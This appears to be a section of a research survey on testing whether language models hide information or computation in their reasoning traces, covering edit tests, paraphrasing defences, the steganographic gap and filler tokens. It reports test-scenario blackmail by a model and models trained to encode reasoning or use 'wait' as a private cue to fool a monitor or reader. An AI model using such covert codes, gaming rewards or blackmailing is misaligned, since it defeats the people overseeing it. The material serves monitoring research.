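In *Thought Branches*, researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested another approach. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model's traces or from the same model's other runs. For the rest, they resampled at the point of insertion and kept sentences with the intended meaning. They repeated the experiment with a whistleblowing scenario.

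They classified the model's immediate response to each insertion by comparing the 128 characters before it with the 128 after it. The model could continue as if nothing had happened, acknowledge the new sentence without changing course, or change its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
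|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as sampled ones. In one case, a handwritten sentence expressed uncertainty just after the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The model ignored it and quoted an email about his keycard.

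But the share of changed plans was nearly the same for handwritten and sampled sentences, at 64.7 and 67.4 per cent. Most of the difference was in how often the model acknowledged the sentence. The final outcomes differed much more, as handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while sampled ones sometimes eliminated it. This may be partly because a changed plan was not always a better one. In one trace, after a handwritten question about whether the approach was right, the model switched from a plan involving Kyle's passcode to one exploiting his affair. In other cases the model may have changed its plan briefly and then returned to the original.

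The insertions all changed the meaning of the trace, so the results apply to surface edits only by analogy. Unlike a missing comma, a sentence of doubt gives the model something to answer or dismiss. Still, the comparison shows that the source of text can affect how much it influences the model. Suppose a model ignored a quarter of surface edits and responded normally to the rest. A hidden signal that should shift the answers by 50 percentage points would then shift them by only 37.5, and the experimenter would need roughly 1.8 times as many rollouts to detect it.

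### Whether models notice edits

A model might also notice that someone has altered its trace and change its behaviour as a result, for example because it infers that it is being tested. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, examined how well four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could detect such changes.

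The models worked on science questions, general academic questions and competition mathematics. The researchers altered half of the traces, so guessing whether a trace had been altered would be right 50 per cent of the time. The smaller edits deleted or paraphrased one step, or added an irrelevant one. The larger edits deleted the second half of the trace, paraphrased all of it, or replaced it with another model's trace on the same problem.

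When the instructions didn't mention possible changes, the models detected them no better than chance. When the instructions did, accuracy was usually only a little above 50 per cent, and often not statistically significantly so. On the science and general academic questions, most results for traces missing their second half were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The models did no better when they had to report a change while still reasoning. They also detected changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for general oddities rather than recognising their own style.

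In a separate test, the researchers told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to identify it. The models chose correctly only a few per cent of the time when the step had been paraphrased or deleted. When an irrelevant step had been added, accuracy ranged from 42.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5 per cent for Qwen3. The models succeeded because the added step fitted so badly. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the added step was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning.

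If models can rarely find a paraphrased step when they know there is one, they will probably not identify a changed comma as tampering, which is encouraging for surface edits. However, a model can respond to odd text without being able to report the oddness. The blackmail experiment found differences between handwritten and sampled sentences without asking the models to notice anything. Napa and colleagues also suspect that proprietary frontier models would be better at detecting changes, but they could not test this because developers don't let outside users insert text into those models' reasoning.

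Experimenters can search the rollouts for remarks about tampering and report how common they are. Discarding those rollouts could bias the comparison, because the remarks appear after the edit.

### Matched edits

To find out how much of a shift comes from disturbance in general, an experimenter can make random edits of the same size and compare their effects:

specific shift = shift after the targeted edit − average shift after the matched edits

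In the example of the shop's pens, removing the blank lines lowered the rate of "yes" answers from 90 to 60 per cent. Suppose the experimenter also makes 19 control edits that change the same number of tokens in the same part of the trace but leave the blank lines alone. If these lower the rate by an average of 6 percentage points, the specific shift is 30 minus 6, or 24 points.

The control edits also provide a simple significance test. If removing the blank lines were no different from the 19 control edits, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift. Flagging the blank lines only when removing them produces the largest shift therefore gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With 200 rollouts for each edit and for the original, the comparison takes 4,200 rollouts.

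Control edits need to be about as natural as the targeted edit, as well as equal in size. Surprisal can help match them. It is defined as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the new text. Replacing "Therefore" with "So" has a surprisal of 5.6 bits if the model gave "So" a probability of 2 per cent. A control that swaps two words, each with a probability of 50 per cent, has a surprisal of only 1 bit and would understate the disturbance caused by the targeted edit.

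In a similar control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the copied activations that had led to correct answers and replaced them with random numbers of the same overall magnitude. The model still answered correctly in 20.7 per cent of those cases. Without the control, these cases would have looked like evidence of stored information, even though the model did not need the activations' particular contents.

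The experimenter can also make the same kind of edit in a sentence that the answer doesn't depend on. If removing a comma there shifts the answers just as much, the original sentence probably held no hidden signal. A low resampling score is not enough to identify such a sentence, because a reliable code survives resampling. A safer choice is a sentence that the experimenter can delete, leaving the rest of the trace in place, without changing the answer. Even that could mislead if another sentence contained a copy of the same signal.

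### A second reader

Random edits don't control for a change of meaning, since the targeted edit may have altered a claim while the random ones didn't. A second model can help detect such a change if it is about as capable as the model that wrote the trace but without access to any private code. If the edit removed something that any competent reader could use, both models should do worse.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn the comparison between readers into a measure called the steganographic gap. It compares how much a trace helps its author with how much it helps the second model. Let U(X) be the best score a model can achieve from the task X alone, and U(X, Z) its best score when it also has the trace Z. Then

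benefit to the author = U_author(X, Z) − U_author(X)

benefit to the second model = U_second(X, Z) − U_second(X)

steganographic gap = benefit to the author − benefit to the second model

Suppose the trace raises the author's accuracy from 40 to 90 per cent and the second model's from 40 to 60. The benefits are 50 and 20 points, so the gap is 30. Dividing by the author's benefit gives a normalised gap of 0.6, meaning the second model missed three fifths of the author's gain. In practice, both models have to answer immediately after reading the trace, so neither can rework the problem in writing.

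The measure detected codes that the researchers had planted. They trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips, one using ordinary words, one using two codewords and one using four. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the ordinary version read the four-codeword version's traces, 0.29 when the two-codeword version read them, and close to zero when a version read its own traces.

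These results also show how hard it is to judge a second model in advance. Both models lacked two codewords, but one could make much better use of the rest. The gap was 0.29 for the two-codeword version, which lacked two of the four codewords, and 0.70 for the ordinary version, which lacked both codewords in the two-codeword traces.

A gap can also appear when there is no code, because the measure compares improvements rather than final scores. The accuracies below are illustrative.

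| Trace and second model | Author, without → with trace | Second model, without → with trace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code, equal ability | 40% → 90% | 40% → 60% | 30 points |
| Plain trace, equal ability | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% | 0 points |
| Plain trace, second model better at the task | 40% → 90% | 60% → 90% | 20 points |
| Plain trace, second model worse at the task | 40% → 90% | 20% → 85% | −15 points |

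In the third row, the second model understands the trace perfectly but has less to gain from it. The opposite distortion appears in a real experiment. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them, and it learned to signal the decision through the tone of the summary. An untrained version of the model could read the tone just as well, and both reached about 88 per cent accuracy. But the normalised gap was −1.00, because the summary helped the untrained version twice as much. The conclusion that any reader could pick up the signal is right, but the number mostly reflects the two models' starting accuracies. Experimenters should report all four accuracies alongside the gap.

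A second model from the same family as the author may cause a different problem, because it might partly understand the author's code. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, the gap was smaller when ordinary GPT-4.1 models read the reasoning than when GPT-5 models did. They suggest that shared habits may have helped the GPT-4.1 readers, or that stricter safeguards may have limited the newer models. Poor prompting can also make a second model look less capable than it is, which inflates the gap. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several second models of different abilities. A gap that persists with capable models is stronger evidence of a code.

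The gap describes a whole trace, but measuring both models again after a surface edit can test one feature. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, removing the blank lines lowers the author's accuracy with the trace from 90 to 62 per cent while the second model stays at 60. The blank lines helped only the author, so a change in the trace's ordinary meaning probably doesn't explain the drop. If both models had lost accuracy, the edit would probably have damaged something that any reader could use.

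Even a loss confined to the author wouldn't prove that the blank lines held a code. GPT-2 and Gemma differed greatly in how much they relied on punctuation, so the author might use blank lines to gather context where the second model doesn't. Copying the layout from a run with a different hidden state but the same number of blank lines would help separate these explanations. The author would keep its places for gathering context, and its answers should move in a predictable direction only if the layout held a code.

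## Which hidden signals would these tests miss?

Synonym and spacing edits cannot remove a signal carried by a trace's content, such as the order in which the model checks the answer options. A model that checks five options one at a time can do so in 120 orders, so the order can store up to 6.9 bits, about three times the number needed to identify one option.

### Signals in the content

Models most easily learned to keep a hidden record in arbitrary choices of this kind. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that signals in patterns of reasoning survived paraphrasing better than signals in keywords. They also found that a paraphraser told which pattern to remove blocked much of the hidden signal.

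To test for such a signal, the experimenter has to edit the choice that carries it. If the check of each option doesn't depend on the others, the experimenter can rearrange the checks into the order used in a run with a different hidden state, then let the model continue. If the order is a code, the answer should shift towards the other run's answer. The answer could also shift because the model favours the option it read last, so the experimenter should use a run whose answer was not the last option checked. Resampling also changes content, but it can miss the signal because the model may make the same choice every time.

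Some content has no visible source, and an experimenter can replace it with a random alternative. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the example of a 20-digit number that doesn't clearly come from anything else in the context. A strong paraphraser could swap it for another random number. But it is difficult to decide which content is arbitrary, and replacing a number that the solution needs would break the solution.

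Comparing how much a trace helps the model that wrote it and a second model doesn't require removing the signal, so it also works on signals that survive paraphrasing. But the comparison can miss a signal if the models are given the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues gave a second model traces with the letters in a cipher and the numerals unchanged. The second model gained about as much from the traces as the original model did in answering the original question. But when the task was to tell whether a trace contained a remark about being under evaluation, the gap between the two models rose sharply with the share of the text in cipher. Resampling and edit tests can also miss signals if they track only the final answer, because a signal might affect something else the model does, or something it does later.

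### A hidden step with a plain result

A model could also do a calculation in coded sentences and then state the result in ordinary words. Editing the trace after that statement would reveal nothing, and neither would editing the coded sentences while leaving the statement in place. The experimenter therefore has to cut the trace before the statement, so that the model must write the result again.

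*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* also notes that infrequent paraphrasing destroys the secret steps but keeps their result. The remedy is to paraphrase after every step, or every few steps, while the model is still reasoning. If the paraphraser runs after every ten sentences, a hidden calculation that takes nine could finish before the first rewording. If it runs after every sentence, the model never reads back its own wording or spacing. The model could still calculate silently, but Schulz and colleagues found a limit of about three or four steps in their tasks.

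Frequent paraphrasing takes a lot of compute because the model has to recompute its cached activations whenever earlier text changes. Rewording only the newest sentence each time would avoid much of this recomputation, since the paraphraser has already reworded the earlier ones. Rewording can also lower performance by removing words that express doubt, so a drop in accuracy would need the same controls as after any other edit.

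A weak paraphraser may leave part of the code in place, while one that is a copy of the suspect model might cooperate with that model. According to the paper, a model could also save its code for rare, high-stakes occasions, which occasional checks would probably miss. Comparing the model's work with and without paraphrasing is more promising for detecting sabotage that takes careful reasoning and has to happen many times.

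### How much a model can compute between words

Computation inside the activations needs no carrier in the text, but the number of layers limits how long a chain of silent steps can be. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* turns this limit into a number that developers can calculate before training. It represents the model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two 32-bit values, and finds the longest path that doesn't pass through a token the model learned to use from human-readable data. For a standard model,

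depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of activations at each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean "round up". The logarithms arise because a circuit can add n numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds. A model with 60 layers, lists of 7,168 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about

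60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160

For a model that reasons in words, doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth. A model that fed its activations back into itself for a thousand steps would be a thousand times as deep. In the paper, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000.

Low depth limits silent computation but doesn't rule out a code. The definition still counts tokens as readable if later training garbles the trace or leads the model to give words private meanings. Depth also doesn't fully predict how well people can monitor a model. The paper notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models, although the company's chief scientist says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper says a moderate increase in depth may plausibly have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

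### Gains from empty tokens

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* measures how much filler tokens help 13 models. With reasoning turned off, the models answered either immediately or after a fixed filler sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format.

The three tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a short program. Most of the models already solved nearly all the counting problems, so the comparison across models covers only the other two. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models.

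| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
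| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Each task had 1,000 problems, so a difference of less than about four points could be chance if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. The largest gain reported in the paper is 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but it often ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. It did so in about 90 per cent of outputs when it had to write the filler itself. The researchers discarded those outputs, so the remaining problems were probably easier. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent open reasoning by writing the filler and the start of the answer themselves. When they didn't, its accuracy was 67 per cent instead of 57 or 58.

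In another experiment, the system prompt told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. With filler, it did so for 44.5 per cent of the odd products, up from 33.5 per cent, and multiplied the other numbers as accurately as before. This shows that filler can help a model pursue a hidden goal. But this goal was easy because a product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model needed only their last digits. Filler gave Opus no significant gain on two harder conditions.

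### Why changing the filler can change the answer

The researchers tried 17 kinds of filler, and the choice mattered a lot. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had five or ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animal names lowered multiplication accuracy from 90.6 per cent to almost zero because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers.

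Filler that is the same for every problem cannot be a code, but editing it can still change the answer, which an investigator might mistake for evidence of one. Each extra token gives the model another place to process the question, and some tokens may work better for this than others. Extra tokens also change the positions of the surrounding text and what the model attends to, and they may prompt a different style of answer.

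The evidence supports more than one of these explanations. On the variable-counting task, a simple classifier could predict the correct answer from Qwen3-235B's activations at animal names 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent without filler and 20 per cent by chance. This suggests that the model was processing the question at those tokens. But in a multiplication test without solved examples, using counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent, and accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when the filler tokens could not attend to the question or anything else before them. That gain cannot come from processing the question at the filler tokens.

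Swapping text between two problems distinguishes a code from filler, because a code must vary with the model's hidden state, while filler can affect the answer even when it stays the same.

| Change | Hidden code in the text | Computation at fixed filler |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different kind of token | answer can change | answer can change |
| Exchange the text between two problems | each answer moves towards the other's | no change, because the text is identical |
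| Exchange the activations at those tokens | each answer moves towards the other's | each answer moves towards the other's |

A model that chooses its own filler could encode information in that choice. The researchers let Qwen3-235B try this during reinforcement learning on multiplication, and one prompt said it could encode its reasoning in which random numbers it wrote and in what order. After training, it scored 73.30 per cent on 10,000 problems when it wrote such numbers and 73.19 per cent when it answered directly, so the numbers gave no measurable benefit. Training the model to imitate filler from Opus 4.5 also produced no gain from filler.

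### Reading the activations at empty tokens

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) exchanged activations in this way in *Reading Between the Dots*. They gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, followed by 100 dots. For pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, they copied the cached activations at the dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question the activations came from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time.

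On a set of linked equations, copying changed the answer in about 35 per cent of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6 per cent. Most of the changes spoiled the calculation, so the rise in rank is stronger evidence than the number of changed answers.

The researchers could also read intermediate values from the activations. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and lists the tokens those activations would predict. Another language model then received the 50 strongest tokens, without the question, and guessed what the first model was computing. The better of two such judges recovered the values in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the task and model.

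Some of that success came from context. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the list might also contain the elements' names, from which a judge could infer the numbers. When the researchers replaced the true values in the list with random numbers, the judge still recovered both true values in 39 per cent of cases for DeepSeek V3, down from 82 per cent, and in 28 per cent for Kimi K2, down from 90 per cent. The judge therefore relied mostly on values that were in the list.

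On the linked equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order by layer as when the model answered directly. This fits the depth limit, since filler lets a model do more work in parallel but adds very little to the longest chain of steps. The method requires access to activations and works best when each hidden value corresponds to a word or number. Brauer and colleagues did not test models trying to hide their computation.

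Neither study shows how much invisible reasoning happens alongside ordinary sentences. If a model also uses the tokens in a trace to compute something the words don't describe, replacing words with synonyms may not disturb that computation as long as the number of tokens stays the same. A null result would then correctly indicate that the specific wording didn't matter, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model was doing other computation.

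### Training hidden work into meaningful text

The researchers who compared the 13 models also tried to train Qwen3-235B to do hidden work in text that had its own meaning. They gave the model two school mathematics problems at once, and it wrote a passage of reasoning for each. Its reward depended on the second answer, and they tried to make it move reasoning about the second problem into the first passage without a monitor noticing.

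In one version, GPT-4o scored how related the first passage was to the second problem, and a higher score reduced the reward. The model reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on the second problem. Accuracy fell to 94.4 per cent when the researchers deleted the first passage, but replacing the whole passage with a single random token restored the original accuracy. The drop therefore came from having nothing in that position and isn't evidence of hidden information.

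In another version, the penalty was the second passage's share of the total length. The penalty is 0.5 when each passage has 100 tokens, and falls to 0.1 if the first passage grows to 900. Once a monitor was in place, the model lowered the penalty by padding the first passage with more reasoning about the first problem. Deleting the first passage did not affect the second answer, but deleting the second passage did.

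These results are largely negative, but the model had easier ways to earn its reward than hiding the second calculation in the first passage. They don't show what it would have learned if hiding it had been the only way.

### "Wait" and "however" as private signals

A different reward did produce a kind of signal. Qwen solved a single problem, and its reward fell if a base model could find the right answer from the same trace. Qwen learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. It used the word as a cue to return to the first answer, while the base model followed the later argument. Qwen also learned to claim that there was not enough information and then ignore that claim.

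The correct answer appeared openly in the trace, so the cue only had to indicate which conclusion was correct. A monitor could become suspicious because the final answer contradicted the end of the trace. To test whether the word "wait" was the cue, an experimenter could replace it with "next" and see whether the model then gave the later answer. If the model still gave the first answer, it might have learned to do so regardless of the word that followed.

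A correlation between "wait" and a change of answer is not a sign of a private code, because the word also has ordinary uses that affect a model's answers. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" often appears near a jump in the probability of an answer, either before the jump, when the model is reconsidering, or after it, when the model is checking its work. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies activations just before the word that help predict it and shape the reasoning that follows.

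*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports a test similar to the replacement test, on a model that nobody had rewarded for misleading a reader. The researchers inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step in traces from an OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning, then checked whether the model restated the step's result with a different value. The model changed the value 1.2 percentage points less often after "Wait," than after "Next," (95 per cent confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0), and the difference did not grow during training.

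When language models judged the continuations instead, "Wait," did seem to prompt more revision, but it did so even in the base model, before reinforcement learning. The main judge was also unreliable, detecting only about 27 per cent of the revisions that experts had identified in a small sample.
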